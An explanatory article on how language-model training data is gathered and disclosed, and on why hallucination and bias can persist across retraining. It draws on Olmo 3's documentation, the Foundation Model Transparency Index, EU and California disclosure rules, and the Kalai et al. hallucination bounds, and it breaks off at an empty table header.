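# Training data origins, hallucination and bias in language models, and whether errors persist across retraining

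## How language models are trained and what the main terms mean

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models and share two faults. They sometimes state falsehoods in fluent, confident prose, and their answers lean in consistent directions on social groups, institutions and political choices. Both faults come partly from the training text, and both can recur when a developer replaces one model with the next. Tracing them requires knowing what text went into a model, at what point, and who wrote it.

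OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, a page for general readers, illustrates training with the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." Early in training, the model fills the gap almost at random. After each attempt, the training program slightly adjusts the model's weights, the large set of numbers that determines its output, so that the word in the real text becomes more probable. After millions of sentences, the model gives "right", "around" and "back" high probabilities. It picks among likely words with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. OpenAI adds that the model keeps no copies of its training text. That is true of the design, but the same page lists removing duplicates as a guard against models repeating what they trained on.

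### From web pages to a base model

Most developers describe their training data only in outline. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle is an exception, so its Olmo 3 models are a good example. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) document every stage of training in *Olmo 3* and release the data, code and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). The models have 7 billion and 32 billion weights, which is small by commercial standards.

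Building a language model starts with a corpus, the body of text the model will train on. Ettinger and colleagues took 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots, running to the end of 2024, of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They filtered out spam and adult sites, very short or very long pages, pages full of symbols or repetition, and anything not in English, which removed 84.6% of the documents. The next step was deduplication. Removing exact copies cut the collection from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies, such as one article under several site headers, cut it to 9.8 billion. The team kept the version with the latest crawl date from each cluster of near-copies. Finally, they removed long passages that recurred across pages. Under 4% of the original documents remained.

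The team then sorted the remaining pages into 24 topics and scored each page for quality with a classifier, a small program that had learned to recognize text resembling a set of good examples. Some of those examples were conversations between people and chatbots. High-scoring pages could enter the training mix up to seven times, while low-scoring ones might be left out. None of these steps tests whether a statement is true, so a well-organized page with a wrong date can pass every filter and enter the mix several times.

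The finished mix held 5.93 trillion tokens. Web pages supplied 76% of it, academic PDFs about 14% and computer code about 7%. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together supplied 0.04%. So the authors at this stage are mostly bloggers, journalists, forum users, researchers and programmers who were writing for other people.

Pretraining on this mix is the first and by far the largest training stage, but its final phases also use text written by models. After the main run, Ettinger and colleagues trained the model on another 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen particular skills, a phase known as midtraining. By the labels in their inventory, just under 58 billion of those tokens are synthetic, which mostly means that another model wrote or rewrote them. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini turned Reddit threads into multiple-choice questions, and a model from Alibaba's Qwen family wrote comprehension questions about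 Wikipedia passages. A further phase taught the model to handle long documents, using exercises written by the previous generation, OLMo 2.

The result is the base model, which in principle reflects the corpus before anyone has tried to turn the model into an assistant. Olmo 3 is a less clear case, because its midtraining mix already contained about 6 billion tokens of instructions with answers, plus worked reasoning from several other models. Comparing a base model with its finished assistant therefore may not cleanly separate what came from the web from what came later.

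### From base model to assistant

A base model continues text. Given a question, it may answer or write more questions, as if continuing a web page of exam problems. Post-training covers the later stages that make the model respond as an assistant. Commercial developers broadly follow this order. Anthropic, for example, says it pretrained Claude Sonnet 5.5 on large and varied datasets and then put it through "substantial post-training".

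Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. The model trains on example prompts paired with answers to imitate. The 7-billion-weight version of Olmo 3 Think, the variant that reasons at length before it answers, trained on about 2.27 million of these examples. Many of the prompts came from real people using chatbots. Most of the answers came from models, chiefly Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1. Training a model on another model's outputs is called distillation. Ettinger and colleagues filtered out answers that mentioned other developers, and reasoning that contained many Chinese characters or reflected "Chinese political values". They evidently expected that a model trained this way could learn the other model's biases as well as its abilities.

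Elsewhere, people still write some of this material. Claude 4's training data included text from data-labeling services and paid contractors, according to a description by Anthropic quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*. OpenAI reports in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that experienced professionals created examples of real office work.

Preference training shows the model two answers to the same prompt and makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse. A human rater or another model may decide which is better. For Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues took every preferred answer from a Qwen model with 32 billion weights and every rejected one from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion, without comparing the answers, because they expected the larger model to usually do better. Training Olmo 3 further to imitate the larger model's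 answers made it worse, but training it on the contrast between the two models' answers made it better. In principle, such training reinforces whatever separates the two models, which could include tone or political slant as well as competence.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes the text it is trained on. It produces several answers to a prompt, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers supply the prompts, roughly 105,000 for Olmo 3 Think, and the scoring rules. In that model's training, a mathematics answer scored 1 if it matched the reference solution and 0 otherwise. Programs had to pass tests. A Qwen model graded open-ended chat answers between 0 and 1. Under the mathematics rule, an abstention (a response such as "I don't know") scores 0, the same as a wrong answer.

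The developer then releases the model. An open-weight release makes the weights public, though the training data may stay private. A fully open release, like Olmo 3, also includes the data and checkpoints. The large commercial developers mostly keep the weights and sell access. After release, users' conversations with the model, including the text it wrote, can become training data for later models. OpenAI may train on conversations from ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, depending on users' settings. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists chats from users who allow their chats to be used for training and data from employees' use of internal models.

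### Hallucination, bias and provenance

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Kalai's birthday is in the autumn, so all three answers were wrong, and the model should have declined to answer each time.

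Definitions of hallucination vary. Kalai and colleagues mention a common alternative to the definition above, in which a hallucination is output with no grounding in the training data or the prompt. The difference matters when the training data is wrong, because a model that repeats a popular myth from the web is hallucinating under the definition above but not under the alternative. In their survey *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) use a broader definition, which includes answers that contradict the user's input or the model's earlier sentences, as well as claims that nobody can verify. They also observe that recent research concentrates on conflicts with established fact.

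Bias is a systematic slant in a model's outputs about groups, institutions or choices. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user asks about a typical elementary school teacher, and the model describes a patient, nurturing woman. They class this as gender bias, but the answer may be accurate, since the user asked about a typical teacher and women hold most such jobs in many countries. Settling the question requires a baseline to compare the answer with.

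The direction of a model's bias can depend on the baseline used to measure it. If women hold 80% of teaching posts in a country and 65% of a model's thousand short stories about teachers there are about women, the stories lean towards men by 15 points relative to the labour statistics, but towards women by 15 points relative to an equal split. Labour statistics seem the natural baseline when the task is to describe the workforce as it is, while an equal split makes more sense when, for example, the model is ranking equally qualified applicants. Another language can also serve as a baseline. If the share of women is 65% in English and 85% in Polish, the answers depend on the language of the question, whichever figure is right. Even this comparison needs care, because Polish, unlike English, has separate words for male and female teachers. For political slant, there is often no official count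 to use, so the choice of baseline is itself open to dispute.

One factual error, such as a wrong birthday, is enough to show a hallucination. A single answer rarely demonstrates bias, so studies of bias need many outputs and a stated comparison.

Provenance is the record of where training text came from and how developers selected and altered it. The survey *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to everything a model takes in, from pretraining to the final adjustments. The Wikipedia portion of Olmo 3 is well documented. It comes from the English and Simple English editions, with a cut-off of March 2023, and developers removed formatting and dropped pages of 25 words or fewer. Synthetic text is harder to trace. For example, GPT-4o mini wrote a quiz question in Olmo 3's midtraining mix from a known Reddit thread, but OpenAI has not published that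 model's training corpus. If the question contains an error that was not in the thread, the error's source cannot be traced any further. Hohensinner and colleagues describe this as uncertainty about sources "growing to a second layer".

### Three ways to explain an error

Why did DeepSeek-V3 answer "3 July"? People who ask this may want quite different things.

Kalai and colleagues offer an explanation for why language models invent birthdays. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one that it has not learned. The researchers prove that a base model fitted well to its corpus should still generate some errors, even if every sentence in the corpus is true. This explains why a class of errors occurs, but not why a model gives a particular wrong date, such as one in July rather than March.

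Or they may want to know which feature of the data produced this particular mistake. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), a different paper from *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, draws on earlier studies to suggest that a false continuation can become more probable than the true one when the true fact is rare in the corpus or when sources express it inconsistently. Someone with access to the corpus could count how often Kalai's birthday appears, but the count alone would not prove the cause. Proving it would require adding the date to more pages, training again and checking whether the error goes away, which is expensive at large scale.

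The remaining question is which training documents led the model to output "3 July". Hohensinner and colleagues call the ability to link outputs to their sources traceability, and they point out that a model's weights contain no links back to the training data. Researchers therefore have to estimate the connection, using methods called training data attribution. An invented birthday may have no source page, since the model may have based it on the general pattern of dates in its corpus. Bias is likely to have the opposite problem of too many sources. If a model usually writes teachers as women, many thousands of ordinary stories may each have contributed a little.

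Answering a question at one of these levels does not answer it at the others. Some errors also have their main cause outside the pretraining corpus. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* lists post-training and answer generation as further stages at which hallucinations arise. Searching the training documents will not reveal a cause such as a scoring rule that never rewards abstention.

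### What survives retraining

Developers and journalists use "retraining" for several operations that leave very different amounts of the old model in place.

The lightest form of retraining is new post-training on the same base model. It starts from the old weights, so everything the base model absorbed from its corpus carries over, including errors, and the new training can only adjust it. Ettinger and colleagues made Olmo 3.1 Think this way, by continuing the reinforcement learning of the 32-billion-weight model for another 21 days after its first release. Its score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 47.6 to 68.1. On PopQA, a test of factual recall, the model scored 33.1 after supervised fine-tuning, 37.0 after preference training, 31.9 at first release and 30.9 after the additional training. So post-training does affect how many facts the model recalls correctly,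 at least within a few points, even though the underlying corpus stays fixed. PopQA scores count only correct answers, so they do not distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. *Represented but misread* (2026), which follows several open models stage by stage, makes the general claim in its subtitle that post-training changes how models read out what they represent.

Variants of one model can share fine-tuning as well as a base model. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), the conversational version of Olmo 3 starts from the reasoning version's supervised fine-tuning, because this improved its performance in mathematics and code. Any slant in those QwQ and R1 answers could therefore have passed into both versions.

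Training a new base model on a largely reused corpus is a much bigger undertaking. The developer starts again from random weights and keeps none of the old model's parameters. But the new model can learn the same errors again, because the reused text still contains any falsehoods, gaps and associations it had before. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 may be examples. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) gives a crawling period from about 2018 to August 2025, and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) gives about 2018 to December 2025. In both, the company states that the model is "not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model". The overlap in dates suggests heavy reuse but does not prove it, since a range of years does not show which pages were included.

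The third operation is training a new base model after removing, correcting or replacing part of the corpus. The new model does not reuse the old weights or train on the deleted text. Developers usually keep some of the old data, however. For Olmo 3, released in late 2025, Ettinger and colleagues replaced the academic papers and much of the mathematics used earlier, but kept a Wikipedia collection from March 2023 and arXiv papers from April 2023. A mistake that Wikipedia's editors fixed in the summer of 2023 is still in that Wikipedia collection, although the web crawl may also have picked up newer copies of the page.

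Older models can influence a new model through its training data, even when it doesn't reuse their weights. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 partly on synthetic data generated by GPT-5.4, and GPT-6 Astra partly on synthetic data generated by GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Officially, neither GPT-5.5 nor GPT-6 Astra is a fine-tune of its predecessor.

Researchers also find it useful to repeat only part of a model's training. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reports an experiment that restarted a small OLMo 2 model from a checkpoint saved at the end of its main pretraining run, then repeated the later training with some of the original text replaced. A control model was post-trained with the same settings. This design keeps the early pretraining intact and changes only the chosen passages, so it takes far less compute than training a new base model and the results are much easier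 to interpret.

Version numbers don't reliably show whether a release has a new base model. Olmo 3.1 uses the same base model as Olmo 3 with more reinforcement learning, while GPT-5.5 has a new base model, judging by OpenAI's statement.

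## What developers disclose about training data

The companies behind the most widely used chatbots mostly publish a few pages of general description of their training data. None publishes an inventory. OpenAI could show how much of GPT-5.2's corpus went into GPT-5.5 by publishing an inventory of each.

An inventory detailed enough for investigating errors would list every source with its version and collection dates. It would give the number of tokens from each source at each training stage and how many times the model trained on them, because a page repeated seven times probably has more influence than one used once. It would describe the filters in enough detail for someone else to run them, since a filter can remove the only page that had a fact right. For text written by a model, it would name the model and give the prompts. It would also list licences, which are mainly a legal matter,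 because a publisher's archive could be missing from a later corpus if its contract ends.

### Transparency scores

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual project led from Stanford, gives AI companies a point for each of 100 kinds of disclosure. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on the flagship models they had in May 2025. Twelve of the points are for disclosing how a company acquired its data, such as the five largest sources of licensed, synthetic and user data, and the name of the company's web crawler. Five more cover the data's size, its mix of languages, its mix of subjects, whether any third party has direct access to it, and whether an outsider could rebuild it from the company's description.

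| Company | Model | Data acquisition | Data properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | 58% | 40% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 33% | 0% |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 33% | 20% |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 25% | 0% |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 17% | 20% |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | 17% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 17% | 20% |
| OpenAI | o3 | 8% | 0% |
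| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 0% | 0% |
| **Average** | | **31%** | **15%** |

AI21 Labs is unusual in describing where its training data came from in some detail but not how much there is or which languages it is in. A reader could therefore list possible sources of an error but not tell which of them mattered.

The average score over all 100 points fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. That drop exaggerates the decline in openness, because Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the indicators and made others stricter. Some companies did become less open, though. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4.

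DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all released their models' weights, but each scored only one point for data properties, for stating the size of its training corpus. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that none of sixteen notable open releases includes the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI.

### Common Crawl

Common Crawl, a public web archive run by a small nonprofit founded in 2007, is the source developers name most readily. It also supplied Olmo 3's web pages. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024), the archive held more than 9.5 petabytes of data going back to 2008, and its founders wanted to give researchers and small businesses the kind of data that only large companies could otherwise collect.

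Common Crawl became central to language models with OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, lists 410 billion tokens of filtered Common Crawl text in a collection of about 499 billion, which is the origin of the often-repeated claim that Common Crawl made up over 80% of GPT-3's training data. But OpenAI sampled smaller sources, such as Wikipedia and books, more heavily during training, so Common Crawl supplied 60% of the text the model trained on. Few developers now publish this much detail about the proportions of their training data.

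Many later corpora are filtered versions of the same archive. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues examined three of them in *Consent in Crisis*. C4 uses a single snapshot from April 2019, RefinedWeb covers 2008 to February 2023, and Dolma covers May 2020 to June 2023.

Common Crawl's archive isn't a representative sample of the web. Its crawler favours sites that many other sites link to, so it is less likely to include pages from marginalized communities, and its coverage leans strongly towards English. Common Crawl also deliberately keeps hate speech, because some researchers study it, and leaves model developers to remove it. The Mozilla Foundation considers the popular filtered versions crude, since many mainly target pornography and boilerplate such as navigation menus.

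Some large sites, including Facebook and the *New York Times*, block the crawler from most or all of their pages. Blocking of AI-related crawlers spread quickly after mid-2023. Longpre and colleagues studied the largest sites in the three corpora and found that by April 2024, nearly 45% of the news sites' text came from sites that completely blocked at least one crawler from an AI developer or web archive, up from 3% a year earlier. These blocks are instructions that crawlers can ignore. They have no legal force of their own and don't delete pages already collected. Where developers respect them, newer crawls should contain less journalism and more text from shops and organizations' own websites. That could plausibly make a model worse on recent events while its older knowledge stays much the same.

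### Disclosure laws

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. They must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the form as a six-page document in three parts. The first part identifies the developer, the model and the broad types of data. The second covers public datasets, private datasets, crawled websites, user data, synthetic data and any other sources. In the third, the developer explains how it handled copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

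The required level of detail is modest by design. Under the Act's preamble, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, by Open Future, a European think tank that had proposed its own version of the form, criticises the Commission for settling for broad ranges instead of exact figures. The middle band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so a corpus could grow a thousandfold and stay in the same band. Licensed data needs less detail than other sources, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Another firm, Pinsent Masons, points out that developers who distil a model also have to disclose only a limited amount. This makes it harder to study how errors pass between models.

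The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office gained powers to enforce the rules on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office won't audit the training content itself, but the law firm WilmerHale expects it to act on complaints and on alerts from a panel of scientists (*European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*).

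Enforcement seems to have greatly increased the number of summaries. Blankvoort and colleagues found only five in January 2026, none of them from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By early December, *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running list kept by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, had 80, along with 46 models that the lab thinks should have a summary but don't. The lab grades each summary for transparency and for usefulness. GPT-6 Astra gets C+ and D+, Claude Opus 5 gets C and D+, and Gemini 3 Pro gets C+ and C. The best grades go mostly to small or public projects, such as Switzerland's Apertus, which gets A and A+. IBM's Granite 4.1 and 4.2 are among the 46 models without a summary, even though IBM had full marks for data in the transparency index a year earlier. The lab's researchers campaign for fuller disclosure, and their grades measure the quality of a summary, not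 its legal compliance.

The summaries' omissions are more informative than their grades. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled, although the form asks for domains. MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reports confusion about how many domains a developer must list. Most developers named Common Crawl without saying which snapshots they used. Google issued one document for a whole family of Gemini models. Some wording was vague, such as Microsoft's statement that it "may use" a given method to filter illegal content.

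California's Assembly Bill 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems offered to Californians and released since the start of 2022, and requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets on their websites. The summary must give the sources or owners of the data, the approximate number of data points, the collection period, and how the data were cleaned and processed. It must also state whether the data include copyrighted, licensed or personal material, and whether the developer used synthetic data. The law provides no standard form and sets no penalty of its own. Developers must post a new summary whenever retraining or fine-tuning materially changes a system's performance. In this respect, the law is more relevant to retraining than the European form is.

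### What a summary can explain about one answer

If a chatbot gives the wrong birthday for a minor scientist, an investigator trying to explain the mistake would want to know whether the right date was in the corpus, how often it appeared, and what else in the corpus resembled it. A summary in either format would give the corpus's rough size, the period of collection and the names of some large datasets, but it wouldn't show whether the right date appeared fifty times or never.

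Summaries are more useful for ruling out explanations of an error. If a model names last year's prime minister and its training data end before the election, the error probably comes from outdated text. The list of models that generated synthetic data can also suggest where an error came from. For example, someone who finds an odd error in GPT-6 Astra can check whether the earlier GPT models that wrote some of its training text make the same error. A shared error wouldn't prove that GPT-6 Astra inherited it, since all of the models could have learned it from the same web pages.

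The most useful undisclosed detail is probably which Common Crawl snapshot the developer used. The archive is public, so anyone who knew the snapshot could search it for a false claim. Finding the claim wouldn't show that the model trained on it, though, because the developer's filters may have removed the page.

A summary is even less useful for studying bias, because its broad ranges hide the proportions that a slant usually depends on. The European form was meant mainly to inform rightsholders, not to diagnose a model's errors. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the form's purpose as helping rightsholders see what types of content developers used and whether developers respected the conditions for lawful text and data mining.

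### The arguments for secrecy and for disclosure

Reuters' *Analysis-EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency* (2024) called training data one of the AI industry's "most closely guarded secrets". Developers see choosing and mixing data as expensive research that a rival could copy at almost no cost if the details were published. xAI made this argument in court when it sued at the end of December 2025 to block California's disclosure law. It claimed that its datasets were trade secrets, that forced disclosure would therefore take its property without compensation, and that the law compelled speech.

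Copyright is another reason for withholding sources. Developers generally maintain that training on public text is lawful, but potential plaintiffs could use a list of sources to decide whom to sue and as evidence in court. Anthropic settled one case brought by authors, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion. Wan and colleagues consider this kind of litigation a continuing incentive for secrecy. They also mention that Anthropic and Google cite security as grounds for withholding some kinds of information. Applied to training data, the security argument would be that anyone who knows which sites a model is trained on knows where to plant false text. That worry is reasonable for small, heavily weighted sources, but it is a much weaker reason for withholding the dates of a Common Crawl snapshot when the use of Common Crawl is already public.

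In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) accuse developers of becoming more secretive to gain an edge and avoid liability. They argue that without disclosure, copyright holders can't check whether developers respected their wishes, privacy regulators can't tell whether sensitive data was used for training, and researchers can't study what the models learned from. Hohensinner and colleagues add that provenance records could help show whether a model's bias came from the data or the training procedure. Developers could then mark the responsible data before the next training run.

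Disclosure also affects how much anyone can trust measurements of hallucination, because a high score on a factual test means less if the test was in the training data. None of the 13 companies in the transparency index disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported.

IBM's perfect score on data shows that a company can be open despite lawsuits and competition. But IBM estimates the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million and sells mainly to businesses, so it may have less to lose by disclosing its training data than a company whose chatbot has hundreds of millions of users. Giving outside researchers confidential access would address much of the concern about competition, since they could search the corpus without publishing it. At most two of the 13 companies earned the point for giving a third party direct access.

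### What outsiders can do without access

Researchers who can't see a model's training corpus often study an open one instead. For example, *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* searches CulturaX, a public collection of web text. They reason that if a phrase or claim is common in one large web crawl, other developers' crawls probably picked it up too. This method can show that the text was available to learn from and roughly how common it was, but not that a particular company kept it or that it caused a model's answer. It also misses licensed text, user conversations and synthetic data.

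C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma all come from Common Crawl, but one may not be a good substitute for another. Longpre and colleagues counted about 10.1 million web domains that appear in all three, which is 64% of the domains in C4 but only 22% of those in Dolma. Although the overlap in text may be higher, because large sites are more likely to be in all three, whether a researcher finds an obscure claim from a small site could easily depend on which corpus they search.

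A second approach is to test what the model has memorized. The researcher gives it the opening of a distinctive passage and checks whether it continues word for word. The passage must be impossible to guess, since any competent model can finish a proverb or a standard legal notice. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues selected 1,800 outputs from OpenAI's GPT-2 that they suspected were memorized and found that 604 contained text from the training data. They needed OpenAI's help to confirm the matches because it had not released the training corpus.

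If a model continues a passage exactly and at length, and the wording couldn't be guessed, that is strong evidence that it trained on the passage in some form. The match doesn't identify the source page, because the model may have learned the words from a quotation, a pirated copy or another model's output. Failure to continue the passage is much weaker evidence that the model didn't train on it. Models memorize only a small part of their training data, mostly text that recurs, and post-training can teach an assistant to refuse to recite. The test also works better for wording than for facts or attitudes. A model can learn a false claim from a hundred differently phrased pages without being able to recite any of them.

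Comparing models with different training cutoffs can narrow down when an error entered the training data. If models with data up to 2021 never produce the error and models with data up to 2023 do, text from the years between is a likely source. Researchers used this comparison and completion tests to trace the nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". But successive models also differ in size, filtering and post-training, any of which could bring out an error that was already in the older corpus. Developers also withdraw old models, after which outsiders cannot run the comparison.

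### What a fully open model adds

Researchers can look up what Olmo 3 was trained on instead of inferring it. Ettinger and colleagues released the text for each stage: the main pretraining mix, the midtraining and long-document mixes, and the examples, preferences and prompts used in post-training. They also released the code that filtered and deduplicated the web pages, the training code, and checkpoints saved during training. Olmo 3's developer, the Allen Institute for AI, is a nonprofit, so it doesn't appear in the transparency index, which covers only companies.

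To trace the wrong birthday, the researcher could search the corpus for the scientist's name and count the pages with the right date, the wrong date and no date. If the right date was on a page in the original crawl but not in the final mix, rerunning the filters would show which one removed it. The checkpoints would show whether the model ever gave the right date a higher probability than the wrong one and, if so, when that changed. Attribution algorithms can rank the documents most likely to have influenced the answer. Outsiders can also change the suspect text and repeat part of the training, since they have the data, the code and a checkpoint to start from.

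Some gaps remain in what is known about Olmo 3's training data, because other companies' models generated much of the later training text and those models' own training data is unpublished. Olmo 3 is also fairly small, and a larger model may retain rare facts that it does not. Researchers who use Olmo 3 to explain an error in GPT-6 Astra or Claude are again relying on a stand-in, although it is much better documented than a web corpus alone.

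## Why rare facts lead to hallucination even when the data are correct

Hallucination can be partly explained without seeing a model's training data. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a base model has a minimum error rate even when its training data are entirely true. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues extended the proof to models that answer questions and can abstain. They also argued that the usual tests of language models discourage them from abstaining.

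The proof is about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts. Kalai and Vempala's example is a sentence about a woman called Alexa Wilkins eating a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A model can't determine whether the sentence is true from any amount of training text unless that text reports the meal. Systematic facts, such as whether brackets match, follow rules. A model that has learned how numbers work can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen that comparison, so there is no statistical reason for it to get the comparison wrong.

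### From writing statements to judging them

Kalai and colleagues start with the task of deciding whether a finished statement is valid, which is easier to analyse than writing one. Half of the statements in this test are true and come from the same source as the training text. The other half are falsehoods, picked with equal probability from all the plausible ones.

Any language model can take the test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. Write E for the set of plausible falsehoods and V for the set of valid statements. The rule is to accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of falsehoods, and to reject it otherwise. The theorem then links two error rates:

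$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

Here err is the probability that a statement the model generates is false, and err_iiv ("is it valid") is the share of test statements that the rule misclassifies. The term δ is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to statements above the threshold and their total probability in the source of the training text.

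The proof treats the two kinds of misjudgement separately. Falsehoods make up half of the test and are all equally likely, so each one the rule wrongly accepts adds 1/(2|E|) to the judging error. The rule accepts a statement only if the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, so the same falsehood adds at least twice as much to the writing error.

Now suppose the rule rejects some true statements. True statements make up half of the test, so the rejected ones' share of the source text is twice their contribution to the judging error. The total probability the model puts below the threshold must be within δ of that share. True statements account for very little of this probability, since there are only |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|. The rest goes to falsehoods. Adding the two cases gives the inequality.

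A single birthday shows how tight the inequality is. Suppose a person's birthday is not in the corpus, and a model always gives a date and treats all 365 as equally likely. Each date gets a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the rule rejects all of them. It misclassifies only the correct date, which makes err_iiv one half. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The inequality therefore gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

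The same inequality also applies to errors unrelated to rare facts. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered that the word "DEEPSEEK", which has one D, has two or three. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spells the word out letter by letter and counts correctly. Kalai and colleagues assume the two models had similar training data, so they attribute the mistake to V3 being a poor model for the task.

### Why abstaining all the time does not refute the theorem

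A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would never state a falsehood, which is consistent with the inequality. Many pages in the corpus state dates, so such a model would fit the corpus very poorly. Its δ would be close to 1, and the inequality would then require no errors.

So the argument depends on δ being small, which is a weak form of calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when the forecast is 30%. For language models, calibration follows from pretraining, which penalizes the model for giving low probability to real text. If the statements above the threshold had too little total probability, multiplying their probabilities by a number slightly above 1 and shrinking the others to compensate would reduce the penalty. Training ought to find such a simple improvement. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is exactly the slope of the penalty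 with respect to that multiplier, so δ is zero when training has reached a minimum.

OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which both papers reproduce, also provide some direct evidence for this. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's confidence closely matched how often it was right, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning.

The theorem therefore limits only base models. A system that answers from a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and abstains on everything else, never hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues accept that post-training could in principle reduce the hallucination rate to zero.

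### The singleton bound

Kalai and colleagues make stronger assumptions to get from the inequality to an actual rate. Each question has one correct answer, picked at random from a list of possible answers, independently of the answers to other questions. The training data consist of N question-and-response examples drawn independently from the same distribution. Each response is either correct or "I don't know", and each answer can be written in only one way. The questions used to measure the model's error rate come from the same distribution as the training examples.

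A singleton is a question that the training data answer exactly once. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N. With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} \;-\; \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} \;-\; \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} \;-\; \delta$$

In the second term, the numerator is 2 because every question has two valid responses, the right answer and an abstention. The denominator is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. The third term allows for an unrepresentative sample and shrinks as N grows. The last term is the miscalibration described earlier.

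The share of training examples that are singletons, meaning facts that appear only once, estimates how often the next question will be about someone whose birthday the corpus doesn't contain. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. By the same reasoning, if a naturalist catches 100 butterflies and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the net, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20%.

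Those people's birthdays had no effect on training, so we can imagine drawing them at random after training has finished. If the rule from the validity test accepts a tenth of all dates, it rejects the true date nine times in ten and accepts a tenth of the false ones, so its average error rate is one half. The average is the same whatever fraction of dates the rule accepts. The inequality doubles this rate, which means an error on practically every question about an unseen birthday that the corpus would have answered with a date.

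The hallucinations in the theorem are therefore about facts missing from the corpus, not the singletons themselves. Kalai and colleagues make this explicit in a second result, which describes a calibrated model that memorizes every birthday in its training data, including those that appear only once, and guesses evenly among all dates for everyone else. Its error rate is at most sr − sr/365 + 13/√N, again with 99% probability. For large N, this is almost the same as the lower bound, so under these assumptions no proof could raise the lower bound much further.

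### An example with birthdays

If the singleton rate is 20%, each person has 364 possible wrong birthdays, and the model is perfectly calibrated, the bound depends only on the number of training examples.

| Birthday examples (N) | Allowance for chance | Minimum error rate for any calibrated model | Maximum for the memorizing model |
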